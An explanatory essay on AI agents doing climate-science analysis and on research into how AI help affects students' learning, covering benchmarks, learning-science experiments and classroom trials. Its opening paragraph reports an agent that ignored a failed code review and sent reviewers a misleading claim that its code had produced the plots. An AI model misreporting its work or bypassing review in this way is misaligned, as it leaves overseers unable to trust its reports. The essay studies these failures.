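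The review also failed in several ways. In four of the seven demonstrations, the agent accepted that its code needed a change but never sent back the corrected version. In the rainfall demonstration, it sent the reviewers a few lines that loaded software libraries and a comment that the code had successfully generated the plots. Both reviewers rejected this, but the agent went straight to its final answer. The rainfall figures came from a real calculation earlier in the session, but someone reading only the polished report could not have known that the review had failed.

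Reviewers can also make correct work worse. Pantiukhin and colleagues describe cases in which two reviewers agreed on a false objection and the agent changed correct code in response. The researchers consider this more dangerous than an ordinary coding error because it is caused by the review meant to prevent errors.

Cui and colleagues' experiments suggest that asking an agent "are you sure?" is a poor check unless it can go back to the data. When GPT-5.5 had only a fixed, compressed set of evidence, raising its reasoning effort from none to high lowered its score from 43 to 26. When it could open files and redo calculations, the same increase raised its score from 51 to 74. A final review added 18 points at the highest effort setting but none at the one below.

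At Columbia, Lopez Gomez was optimistic about this step. He argued that agents can write tests as easily as they write code, so scientists will no longer be able to skip verifying their results because it is "too much work." Mohammed was more worried about silent failures, especially when translated code does not match the original exactly. Both may be right, since a test catches only the faults someone thought to test for. Mol lists "black box" software and data analysis among the perceived threats to science.

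### Testing the trend and explaining it

Suppose the script has produced a count of heavy-rain days for each of 45 monsoon seasons. The usual next step is to fit a straight line,

count = a + b × year + random variation

and divide the slope b by its standard error. The result leads to a p-value, the probability of getting a slope at least this steep if there were no trend. An agent needs only the column of counts to produce all of this and a sentence announcing whether the trend is "significant".

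The simplest version assumes that each year is independent of the last. If wet years tend to follow wet years, the record contains less information than its length suggests. A common approximation is

effective number of years = n × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)

where n is the number of years and r is the correlation between one year and the next. With n = 45 and r = 0.2, the student has the equivalent of only 30 independent years. Repeated testing is another trap. In 100 grid squares with no real trend, about five will pass a 5% test by chance, and an agent can try every square and several definitions of heavy rain in a few minutes. The student has to know that all those attempts count.

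CMIP-Forge has had mixed success with uncertainty. In a project on shifts in North Atlantic pressure patterns, the agent itself concluded that one 30-year run per model could not separate the effect of warming from natural variation. In a project on Mediterranean summers, it projected about 0.4°C more warming for Greece and Turkey than for Spain and Portugal. The three models disagreed by more than 2°C within these areas, so the ranking meant very little. The agent pointed this out because the user had told it to. A student who did not know to ask might have received the ranking without the caveat.

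The agent then draws the plot and explains it. Plotting is probably the safest step to hand over. In Skeptical Science's *The AI-Augmented Scientist*, a climate researcher describes how easily AI turns his old static plots into interactive ones. He can now build and host a website in a day, which he had never done before, though he may not have learned much about building one.

Agents are also very good at reading evidence that someone else has chosen. GPT-5.5 correctly answered 98% of the questions in GeoMMBench, a test based on geoscience images, after Cui and colleagues corrected the test's faulty questions and gave the model a general guide to the question types. The human reference score was 86.5%.

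Explaining a whole project is harder. CMIP-Forge found that South Asian monsoon rainfall rises by about 25% by the end of the century under very high emissions, and all three of its chosen models showed an increase. For the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, the average increase was 39%, but the write-up made clear that the models differed even on whether rainfall would rise or fall. These results are useful, but they concern average rainfall in the future, and the student asked about heavy rain in the past. The 25% figure is soundly calculated, but it would not support a claim about worsening floods in the student's essay.

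### How often the whole chain holds

Cui and colleagues divided each task into about 27 items, such as the right time window, a particular quantity or the physical cause. Claude Fable 5 had the highest average, with 85% of items correct. To pass a task, an agent had to get at least 95% of the items right, which allows only one miss in 27. Claude Fable 5 passed only 26% of tasks, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed the most, with 35%.

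*TerraBench* (2026) found a similar gap on other Earth-science tasks, where the leading models were much better at using tools than at reaching correct final answers. Developers have since released stronger models, so agents probably do better now. Still, if most steps are right, a beginner has little reason to suspect the one that isn't, and a wrong time window early on can change every later result.

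A more open-ended test had more impressive results. In *SciExam for ENSO*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve agent systems six hours each to build a small model of El Niño from observations. Each agent first had to process data from 1980 to 2014 into five monthly series covering ocean temperatures, currents, winds and the depth of the warm upper layer. It then wrote checks, which the researchers froze so that it could not relax them later, and used them to improve its model. Hidden tests measured whether the model could reproduce El Niño's statistics, reconstruct missing variables and forecast the years from 2015 to 2024.

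Six of the twelve final models scored higher than one that Zhang and other colleagues had published in 2024. Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 0.515 out of 1, compared with 0.378 for the published model. The comparison was not entirely even, because the published model's developers had not tuned it to this combined score, and the published model still reproduced the statistics best. The agents produced competitive El Niño models in six hours, which many doctoral students would be pleased to do in six months.

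People had framed much of the problem. They chose the five variables, wrote the recipe for processing the data, specified the general form of the equations and divided the work into stages. Zhang and colleagues explain that agents given only a broad goal can stall in planning and never produce a model. More freedom did not always help. When they let Fable 5.1 search online for other data, it fitted its model to a widely used El Niño index instead of the data in the task, and its best score fell.

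A good score also did not show why a model worked. Warm events in the eastern Pacific tend to be stronger than cold ones, and scientists disagree about whether this is because the ocean and atmosphere respond nonlinearly to each other or because random disturbances, such as bursts of wind, change in strength with the state of the system. Zhang and colleagues stripped nine of the better models down to their essential parts and found that five fitted the first explanation and four the second. GPT-5.5's model could be reduced to fit either explanation with almost the same score. Fable 5.1's model improved when the researchers removed all the nonlinear terms from its predictable part. A student who took the original equations as an account of how El Niño works would have studied terms that were unnecessary to the model.

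### What students actually hand over

These tests measure what agents can do, but students may ask them to do much less. There are no reliable figures on how often climate students use AI for each step. In the same month as Boos's talk, Carapezza (2026) reported in *‘Cognitive surrender’*, for the Boston public broadcaster GBH, that colleges are having to reconsider what they want students to learn and how to measure it.

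A survey of students' AI use would be more useful with separate questions about choosing the research question, selecting data, writing code, checking results and interpreting them, and about whether students tried each step themselves first. Answers to "Have you used AI in your coursework?" would not distinguish a student who asked AI for help with an axis label from one who handed it the monsoon project.

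Pierre Gentine, who directs LEAP and worked on the land-model translation, raised the training problem at Columbia. He welcomed the new code, which he said is easier to read and more inclusive because it is in Python. But he said that scientists of his generation had gained their intuition through hands-on experience, and he feared for junior scientists who now use agents at scale. He asked, "How can we still build that in the younger generation?"

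## How people learn to solve problems, and what AI help can remove

Gentine's question depends on the idea that scientists learn something from hands-on work that they would not learn from a finished result. Psychologists have studied that idea for over a century, mostly with word lists, school mathematics and physical skills, and hardly ever with anything like climate science. Their experiments partly support it, and also suggest that good homework can hide a student's failure to learn.

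### Doing well now and learning for later

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, distinguish learning from performance, though teachers often treat them as the same thing. Performance is what someone can do during or just after practice. Learning is the fairly permanent change that lets them do it weeks later or in a new setting. Practice that produces more mistakes sometimes produces more learning.

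Among the experiments they review, those on physical guidance come closest to the worry about AI. In one from 1968, people practised tracking a target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding their movements. The guided group did better during training and on tests soon afterwards. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group did no better than people who had only watched.

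Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study of troubleshooting in a simulated chemical plant. Trainees who practised on highly varied faults made more errors during practice than trainees whose problems were all alike, but they solved more new problems on a later test.

Bjork distinguishes how easily a person can recall something now from how firmly it is connected to the rest of what they know, and says that practice strengthens those connections less when recall is already easy. If that is right, a student who works with the correct formula on the screen gains little from using it, because she doesn't have to recall anything.

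### Recalling an answer, and producing one

Retrieval practice means recalling something from memory instead of looking at it again. Roediger and Karpicke (2006), in *Test-Enhanced Learning*, gave 180 undergraduates a short passage about the Sun or sea otters and four periods to learn it. One group read the passage in all four periods. Another read it in the first and spent the other three writing down whatever they could remember, with no feedback.

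Five minutes later, the readers recalled 83% of the passage and the students who had tested themselves recalled 71%. Among those who came back after a week, the self-testers recalled 61% and the readers 40%, even though the readers had gone through the passage about 14 times and the self-testers only three or four. A teacher who compared the methods with a quiz the same afternoon would have chosen rereading, even though it led to less recall a week later.

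Producing an answer also helps people remember it. In the usual experiment, some people read a pair of words such as "hot–cold", while others see only "hot" and have to supply the opposite. The second group tends to remember more. Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues (2018), in *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials*, cite an average benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for producing answers and 0.50 for retrieval practice. With typical test scores, a gain of 0.40 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to above about 66% of it.

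Guessing can help people learn even when the guess is wrong. Soderstrom and Bjork describe experiments in which people tried to guess the word paired with "whale". They almost never guessed the correct answer, "mammal", but they remembered the pair better than people who had simply read it. These experiments tested simple memory, though, and producing an answer helps more with simple tasks than with difficult ones.

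### The Earth without a greenhouse effect

A standard exercise in climate physics has more of the parts of real problem-solving. The student has to estimate how warm the Earth would be without a greenhouse effect. Sunlight arrives at S = 1361 watts per square metre, and the planet reflects a share a = 0.3 of it. Each square metre at temperature T radiates σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ in standard units. A planet with a steady temperature must radiate as much energy as it absorbs, so the student writes

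S(1 − a) = σT⁴

and gets about 360 K, or 87°C. This is absurd. The real average is about 15°C, and removing the greenhouse effect should make the planet colder.

Her arithmetic is fine, so she has to go back to the physics. She may waste some time on the units before she asks which square metres the equation refers to. Sunlight comes from one direction, so a planet of radius R intercepts only as much as a flat disc of the same radius, with area πR². But it radiates from its whole surface, which has an area of 4πR². The correct balance is

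πR² × S(1 − a) = 4πR² × σT⁴

and therefore

T = (S(1 − a) ÷ 4σ)^(1/4) ≈ 255 K

or about −18°C. The missing 4 had made the answer too high by a factor of 4^(1/4), about 1.41. She may also notice that R has cancelled, so the size of the planet doesn't matter. The 360 K turns out to answer a different question: how hot the ground would get directly beneath the Sun, if it had to radiate away all the heat it absorbed there.

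If an AI assistant supplies the correct line at the start, the student skips this process. She gets 255 K in a few seconds, and her homework is better than it would have been. But she has not had to predict roughly what the answer should be, notice a wrong answer, or work out why the 4 is there.

The mistake in this exercise is easy to learn from because 87°C is obviously wrong. If she had left out the reflected sunlight instead, she would have got 278 K, or 5°C, which looks reasonable. She could have handed that in and learned nothing from the error. Many of the mistakes in climate code described earlier also produce results that look reasonable.

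### Which part of the task the student hands over

Asking the assistant for the formula is cognitive offloading, or handing part of a mental task to a tool or another person. Risko and Gilbert (2016), in *Cognitive Offloading*, define it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture or setting a reminder on a phone.

Nobody worries about those kinds of offloading, and the student was already offloading when she used a calculator to take the fourth root. She lost very little by doing that because the exercise is not about roots, but she loses more by offloading the geometry, which she was supposed to learn.

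Offloading may also make errors harder to catch. In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, researchers inserted information into the external stores people were using in place of memory. People rarely noticed, and they often came to remember the inserted information as genuine. The experiments tested memory, not physics, but a student who has never derived the formula is in a similar position if the assistant leaves out the 4, because she has nothing of her own to compare it with.

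### Would an explanation do just as well?

An AI assistant can supply the formula and also explain the disc, and its explanation may be clearer than what the student would have reached alone. Research on productive failure is directly relevant, although it did not involve AI. In this teaching method, students try to solve a problem before they have learned the concept it requires. They usually fail, and the teacher then uses their attempts to explain the concept.

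Kapur and Bielaczyc (2011), in *Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure*, tried productive failure with 14- and 15-year-old boys in Singapore who had not yet learned about the standard deviation. Groups of three had two lessons to invent a way to measure which of three footballers was most consistent, using the goals each had scored in each of 20 years. Each group produced about seven ideas, such as counting how often a player scored exactly his average, but no group found the standard deviation. Their teacher then spent two lessons comparing their ideas and explaining the usual formula.

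In each of three experiments, the researchers compared a class taught this way with another class that had the same teacher. In the first experiment, the other class had ordinary teaching followed by practice. In the second, it spent two lessons studying and ranking earlier students' solutions, rewritten as clear worked examples, and then got the same explanation as the productive-failure class. In the third, the teacher explained ten key points about the formula from the start, including why the deviations must be positive. The scores below are out of 10, with the productive-failure class first.

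| Comparison class | Calculating the standard deviation | Insight into the concept | Applying it to a slightly different problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teaching first | 8.7 and 8.7 | 6.1 and 3.0 | not tested |
| Studying supplied solutions first | 9.6 and 9.4 | 4.8 and 3.4 | 7.5 and 5.1 |
| Teaching first, with ten key points | 9.5 and 9.7 | 4.4 and 3.6 | 7.9 and 7.1 |

All the classes learned to do the calculation equally well. The productive-failure classes understood it better, even when the other class had been given similar attempts to study. A thorough explanation closed much of the gap, and the last difference in the right-hand column was too small to be statistically reliable. So a good explanation from an assistant would probably give the student most of what she needs, though perhaps not all.

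These were small experiments on whole classes, so some of the differences may have come from the classes themselves. But *Productive Failure in Learning Math* reports two randomised studies with the same pattern. Students who tried the problem first were equally skilled at the procedure and did better on understanding and transfer. Kapur and Roll (2023), in *Productive Failure*, summarise a meta-analysis of 166 comparisons with more than 12,000 participants, in which trying first improved understanding and transfer by an average of 0.36 standard deviations and made no difference to procedural skill. Kapur developed the method and co-wrote the meta-analysis, so an independent one would be useful.

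Kapur and Roll add that the method has not worked as well for general skills that apply across subjects. A student who struggles with a problem about the Earth's temperature will probably understand energy balance better, but there is much less reason to think she will get better at solving problems in general. If problem-solving in climate science consists largely of many such pieces of understanding, she would need to do many of these exercises.

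### The case for showing beginners the answer

Other psychologists think beginners should see the solution first. Kapur and Bielaczyc quote a well-known 2006 paper in which Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that, with new material, "learners should be explicitly shown what to do and how to do it".

Their argument rests on cognitive load theory, which Sweller developed. People can hold only a few new items in mind at once, and a beginner who searches for a solution uses up that capacity. She may stumble on the answer without noticing why it worked. A worked example, which is a problem with its full solution written out, lets her focus on the reasoning.

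How much someone has to hold in mind depends on what they already know. In *The Worked Example Effect, the Generation Effect, and Element Interactivity* (2015), Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller estimate that solving x + 5 = 8 involves about nine connected elements for a beginner, who has to keep track of the symbols and of why subtracting 5 from both sides is allowed. For someone who knows algebra, the equation and its solution are one familiar element.

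They tested the idea on 33 ten-year-olds in Chengdu, China. When the task was to memorise geometry formulas, children who wrote them out from memory did better than children who reread them. The next task was to find the areas of shapes made from two simpler ones, a problem with about 20 connected elements. Children who alternated between studying a worked example and solving a similar problem scored about 0.65 standard deviations higher than those who had to solve every problem themselves.

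By contrast, solving the problems worked better than studying examples for 36 thirteen-year-olds who had studied the topic a year before. Both groups were small, and the researchers estimated the mental load without measuring it. They also gave the tests immediately, so the examples may have improved only short-term performance. But Chen, Kalyuga and Sweller (2016), in *Relations between the worked example and generation effects*, found the same pattern on delayed tests.

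The review by Chen, Castro-Alonso and colleagues includes even stronger evidence against the idea that struggle is always good for students. People learned to find faults in electrical circuits, a skill one would expect them to learn by doing. One group studied only worked examples, while the other alternated between examples and problems. The two groups did equally well at first, but the group that studied only examples did better on a later test.

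### When to struggle and when to look

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, partly because they studied students with different amounts of knowledge. Soderstrom and Bjork themselves say that a difficulty stops being useful if the learner can't overcome it. A student who has never seen σT⁴ is unlikely to find the missing factor of 4 and may spend an hour converting units, so she should see the derivation. A student who knows that warm objects radiate and remembers the area of a sphere knows enough to find the mistake. The same person can be a beginner at one step and competent at the next, for example if she is new to radiation but has written Python for years.

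Timing also explains some of the difference. The ten-year-olds who had to solve every problem themselves got no explanation afterwards, whereas Kapur's students who tried first then got two lessons of it. Everyone in his experiments got an explanation, either before or after trying the problems. So asking an assistant about the 360 K after twenty minutes of looking for the error is fairly close to productive failure, unlike asking it for the formula at the start.

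The children in Chengdu who studied worked examples also had to solve a similar problem straight after each one. A student who copies the assistant's solution into her homework skips that second step. She could close the window and work out the temperature of Mars, which receives about 589 watts of sunlight per square metre and reflects about a quarter of it. She should get roughly 210 K, but she can do that by putting new numbers into the old formula. A better test is a planet that always keeps the same face to its star and moves no heat to the dark side. If the lit side has a uniform temperature, only half the surface radiates, and she has to know where the 4 in the formula came from to see that it becomes a 2.

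Finally, it matters whether the student will have to do the step alone later. Soderstrom and Bjork point out that memory benefits when practice uses the same mental processes as the eventual test. A student doesn't need to practice fourth roots if she will always have a calculator. But if she will have to judge an agent's results, she needs to practice noticing implausible numbers, and reading a long series of correct solutions gives her very little of that practice.

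AI help therefore seems most likely to damage learning when a student knows enough to attempt the step, asks before trying, and will need to do it unaided later. For a complete beginner who studies the solution and then tries a similar problem, the same help could teach more than struggling alone. But as she improves, full solutions that taught her a great deal in October may hold her back by March, and she would have to notice that she no longer needs them.

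### Why easy work feels like learning

Students are not very good at judging how well they have learned something. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, the students who read a passage four times were the most confident that they would remember it in a week, rating their confidence at 4.8 out of 7. Those who had tested themselves three times rated theirs at 4.0, but a week later they remembered about 50% more than the students who had only read the passage.

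People seem to judge how well they have learned something partly by how easily it comes to them at the time. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which people answered general-knowledge questions and predicted which of their answers they would recall later. They expected to recall the answers that had come quickly, but they recalled more of those that had taken longer. In another study, people made the same predictions for a test in a week as for a test straight away, as if they would forget nothing in between.

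A clear derivation from an assistant is easy to follow, so a student may believe she could have written it herself. If the assistant did her homework, her marks won't reveal the mistake. She could check by trying to derive the formula on a blank page a week later, but that will feel slower and less successful than asking for another explanation.

Experience alone doesn't always fix this. Soderstrom and Bjork report that people learned to recognise painters' styles better when they saw different painters' work mixed together than when they saw it in blocks, one painter at a time. Even after taking the test, most of them said the blocks had helped them more. Teaching people how learning works is more promising. In one survey, 93% of students thought that studying something in a single stretch was more effective than spreading the work out, but a course on cognition or direct teaching about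 study methods made such mistakes less common.

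## Experiments on unrestricted AI help and later unaided work

The most direct way to test Boos's warning is to have some people practise with AI and others without it, then give everyone the same test without AI. Researchers have done this with schoolchildren, undergraduates and programmers, mostly using an unrestricted assistant, which gives full answers on request. Their results conflict, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in how people used the assistant and what reason they had to learn.

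### Mathematics practice in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a trial at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. According to PsyPost, it involved nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute mathematics sessions. The newsletter Forked Lightning reports that students heard a standard lecture, practised on problems, and then took an exam without help. The classes differed only in what they used for practice. Some used GPT Base, a chat assistant much like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which looked similar but gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. The rest had only traditional resources such as the textbook.

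KQED reports that students with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI but scored 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did only about as well on the exam as those without AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards therefore removed the harm to exam scores.

The 17% loss is relative to a low average mark. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) convert the loss to 0.19 standard deviations, using a standard deviation of 0.277 on the original scale. These figures imply average exam marks of roughly 31% without AI and 26% after practice with GPT Base, which is a real but modest loss.

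*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, suggests in its abstract that students tried to use GPT-4 as a "crutch" during practice. The trial's main weakness is that students took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the results can't show how much either group remembered a month later. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each kind of practice, and fifty classes provide much less information than 1,000 separately assigned students would.

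### Fifteen minutes of fractions

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested 1,222 people recruited online in the United States. In their first experiment, 354 people received 15 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. GPT-5 already had the solutions, so they only had to type "answer?" to get one. The sidebar then disappeared without warning. On the last three problems, the people who had used it solved 57%, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. They also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

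That gap is probably too large, because the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and solving three was easy with GPT-5. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but only six of the 191 with it, so the group without AI probably lost more of its weakest members. In a second experiment, with 667 people, the researchers instead based exclusions on a short test given before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to 71% versus 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, had a larger gap, 76% versus 89%, and a clear difference in skipping.

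These adults could already do simple fractions and are unlikely to have forgotten how in a quarter of an hour. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems and seen the correct solution after each mistake, which may explain much of their lead.

But missed practice may not be the whole explanation. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, 11 percentage points lower than their success rate on the opening test. People who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and the success rate for people without AI hardly changed between the two tests. People chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for answers may have cared less about the task from the start, although the groups had similar scores on the opening test.

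Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds makes unaided work feel slow and difficult by comparison. This could matter in climate research, where a fault in the code may take days to find. But the participants earned a fixed fee and knew there was no penalty for wrong answers, so they lost nothing by skipping a fraction problem. The researchers also tested them immediately and don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

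### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

Climate students often have to learn a new code library when they start a project. Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied a similar task in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They recruited 52 people who wrote Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, including a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write the complete solution.

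They then took a quiz, without AI, on reading Trio code, finding faults in it and explaining the main concepts. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 15% of the available marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. The AI group was not reliably faster either, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The largest gap was on the debugging questions. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the task, compared with one for the typical AI user. Some of these errors appear when a program calls a Trio function without waiting for its result, and fixing them requires understanding how the library works. The people without AI seem to have learned from errors that AI users avoided with the assistant's help, which supports Gentine's point about hands-on experience.

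Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
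| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The people who kept asking the assistant to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. The two people in the top row had it write their code and still learned, but they had to do some work afterwards to understand what it had written. Typing out the assistant's code by hand instead of pasting it made little difference to quiz scores.

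These groups are very small, and people chose their own approach, so the better programmers may simply have asked better questions. The study took about an hour and ended with the quiz. The participants also weren't much like students. Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the work, describes them as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had at least seven years of coding experience. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible and paid them a flat fee, which gave them little reason to study the library.

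The AI users had some idea of what they had missed. They rated their own learning lower than the other group did, and some commented that they had felt "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require even less input from the user.

### An experiment in which ChatGPT helped

Contractor and Reyes got the opposite result with ordinary ChatGPT. In spring 2025, they gave 211 Middlebury College undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, gene editing or carbon capture) and write an essay of about 500 words on it. Half the students could use AI for this, but nobody could use it on the test that followed. A week later, all the students unexpectedly had to take another test and write a second essay without AI.

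Students in the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test, a gain of 0.28 standard deviations. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 standard deviations, and graders rated their unaided essays 0.24 standard deviations higher. The later gains are less certain, with p-values of about 0.07 and 0.08. Students in the AI group also broke the rules more often on the first test, though nobody did in the second session. Excluding the students who admitted breaking them reduces the first gain to 0.15 standard deviations.

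Contractor and Reyes read the chat logs and found that 61% of users had used ChatGPT only for explanations, 27% had also had it do some of the work, and 9%, about six people, had only had it do the work. This last group's first essays scored 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later scored slightly below theirs. A group this small is weak evidence, though the pattern matches the one among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

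Contractor and Reyes use a simple model to explain why the same tool can help one student and harm another. Suppose a student puts effort R into reading and W into writing. Her knowledge K and the quality of her essay Q are

K = aR + bW

Q = W + cK

where a and b are how much she learns from each activity, and c is how much her knowledge improves the essay. She values knowledge at k and essay quality at q, and each extra unit of effort is harder than the last. Her best choices are then

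R = ma(k + cq)

W = m[b(k + cq) + q]

where m is larger for a student who finds effort easier. If AI writes the essay, its quality no longer depends on her, so every term with q disappears. Leaving aside any benefit from AI's explanations, she chooses R = mak and W = mbk. A student who cares only about her mark has k = 0, so she does nothing and learns nothing. Before AI, that student would have learned something anyway, because she had to do the work to get the mark.

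The model may also help explain why the experiments disagree. At Middlebury, each correct test answer earned a ticket in a draw for $100 prizes, whereas Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat fee and asked them to work quickly. The tasks also differed. Answering questions and writing an essay about carbon capture require knowledge and argument, but not repairing a faulty program or calculation.

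Contractor and Reyes also warn against concluding that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. Both groups in their experiment studied for about 33 minutes and had little else to do. A student working in her room could use AI to finish the essay in five minutes and then stop studying.

### What other trials found

Contractor and Reyes combined 14 other randomised trials in which students practised with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, practising with AI raised test scores by 0.19 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). By contrast, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) states that controlled experiments have repeatedly found later unaided ability to be flat or reduced.

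Part of the difference comes from the choice of studies. Contractor and Reyes included only trials with students, so their average leaves out Shen and Tamkin's programmers and the adults Liu and colleagues recruited online. It also includes trials of several systems that were guided by teachers or set up for teaching, so it doesn't measure the effect of unrestricted assistants.

The trials of ordinary chatbots gave mixed results. Bassner and colleagues had introductory programming students in Munich do a 90-minute Java exercise, and those with ChatGPT did better on the exercise but learned no more than those without AI. Franco and colleagues found almost no effect on 572 students learning Esperanto in Nottingham, although those with AI attempted fewer practice questions. In two small German experiments on Python, Lehmann and colleagues measured gains of 0.25 and 0.42 standard deviations,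 neither statistically reliable on its own. The larger gains came mainly from small trials in medicine and dentistry. In one, dental students who trained for a week with videos and ChatGPT scored 0.67 standard deviations higher on a practical test than those who had only the videos.

The average effect is therefore a poor guide to what will happen to a particular student. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis of university studies, found no statistically significant difference in the effect by discipline, length of study or version of the AI model. This gives no particular reason to think that climate science would be an exception, but a real difference could have gone undetected, especially since the studies vary so much in other ways.

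### Months and years of homework

These experiments were all far shorter than a degree. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) used up to 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The students also reported when they had started using AI, and about 80% had started by June 2025.

For each starting month, the researchers calculated

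effect of AI = change in scores among students who started − change over the same period among students who never did

After six months, homework scores had risen by 18% of the average, and the time per assignment had fallen from 64 to 45 minutes. Scores on closed-book monthly exams had fallen by 20%. Losses on the high school and college entrance exams took about two years to reach their full size, 24% and 18% respectively. If these estimates are right, an afternoon-long trial could miss most of the harm.

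The losses depended heavily on how students did their homework. About 81% of the AI users finished it faster than the fastest students without AI, which suggests they were copying answers. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored about as well on exams. Strömberg and colleagues also think copying explains why the loss built up slowly in China but appeared at once in Turkey. GPT Base already contained the practice questions, while the Chinese students had to learn how to get their homework done with general-purpose tools.

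The calculation is valid only if both groups' scores would have changed in the same way without AI, which may not be true. For example, a student who is losing interest in school may start using AI for that reason, and their marks would have fallen anyway. Students also reported their starting dates from memory or from the registration dates in their apps, so some dates will be wrong.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. A 20% fall is 1.4 standard deviations of the students' average scores, or about 0.7 by the usual measure for a single subject. Even the smaller figure would take a student from the middle of the class to about the bottom quarter. By comparison, Contractor and Reyes cite a median effect of 0.10 standard deviations across 747 randomised trials of educational programmes.

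Data from an online mathematics platform suggest a similar effect. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) compares problems that students could easily give to a chatbot with problems that were harder to give to one, and supervised work with unsupervised work. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the study covers 3.2 million interactions over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the problems that AI could easily do and later did worse on supervised questions that tested what they remembered. FutureEd cautions that this does not settle how much students use AI or how much it harms their learning.

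*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a survey by Choudhuri and colleagues of 299 science and engineering students. The researchers propose that handing work to AI makes students less able to do it alone, so they hand over more. The slow growth of the losses in China would fit that cycle, but a survey can't show that the cycle is happening.

A longer randomised study, *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026), followed undergraduates for seven weeks after a lesson that began with AI-assisted practice. Students who then had to recall the material at intervals did better than those who studied with AI as they liked. Because everyone had used AI at the start, the study compares ways of studying after AI help and can't show whether students would have been better off without it.

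### Brain recordings

*Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, drew far more attention than its evidence justifies. The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. *PAUSE* reports that those who used ChatGPT had the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. They also seemed less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that session.

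*Comment on*, a published commentary by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), criticises the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reported results, and questions whether other researchers could reproduce the analyses. A simpler objection is that someone who lets ChatGPT write an essay does less of the work, so we would expect less brain activity associated with writing. That doesn't mean the person has become worse at writing. The poor recall is more relevant as evidence of harm, because it suggests that people learned less from essays they had not really written.

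### Doctors who already had the skill

All these studies concern people who were learning or practising, and they provide little evidence about whether experts lose a skill they already have. The best-known evidence on that comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer.

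Four Polish centres introduced AI that detects adenomas, a type of growth in the colon, at the end of 2021. According to The Hospitalist, the centres then randomly chose which colonoscopies to do with it. Budzyń and colleagues looked back at more than 1,400 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before or after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval for the fall of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

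Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected doctors' overreliance on AI was partly responsible. That is plausible, since doctors used to a program that marks suspicious spots may search less carefully without it. If the estimate is right, about one patient in 17 had adenomas that the doctors missed but would previously have found.

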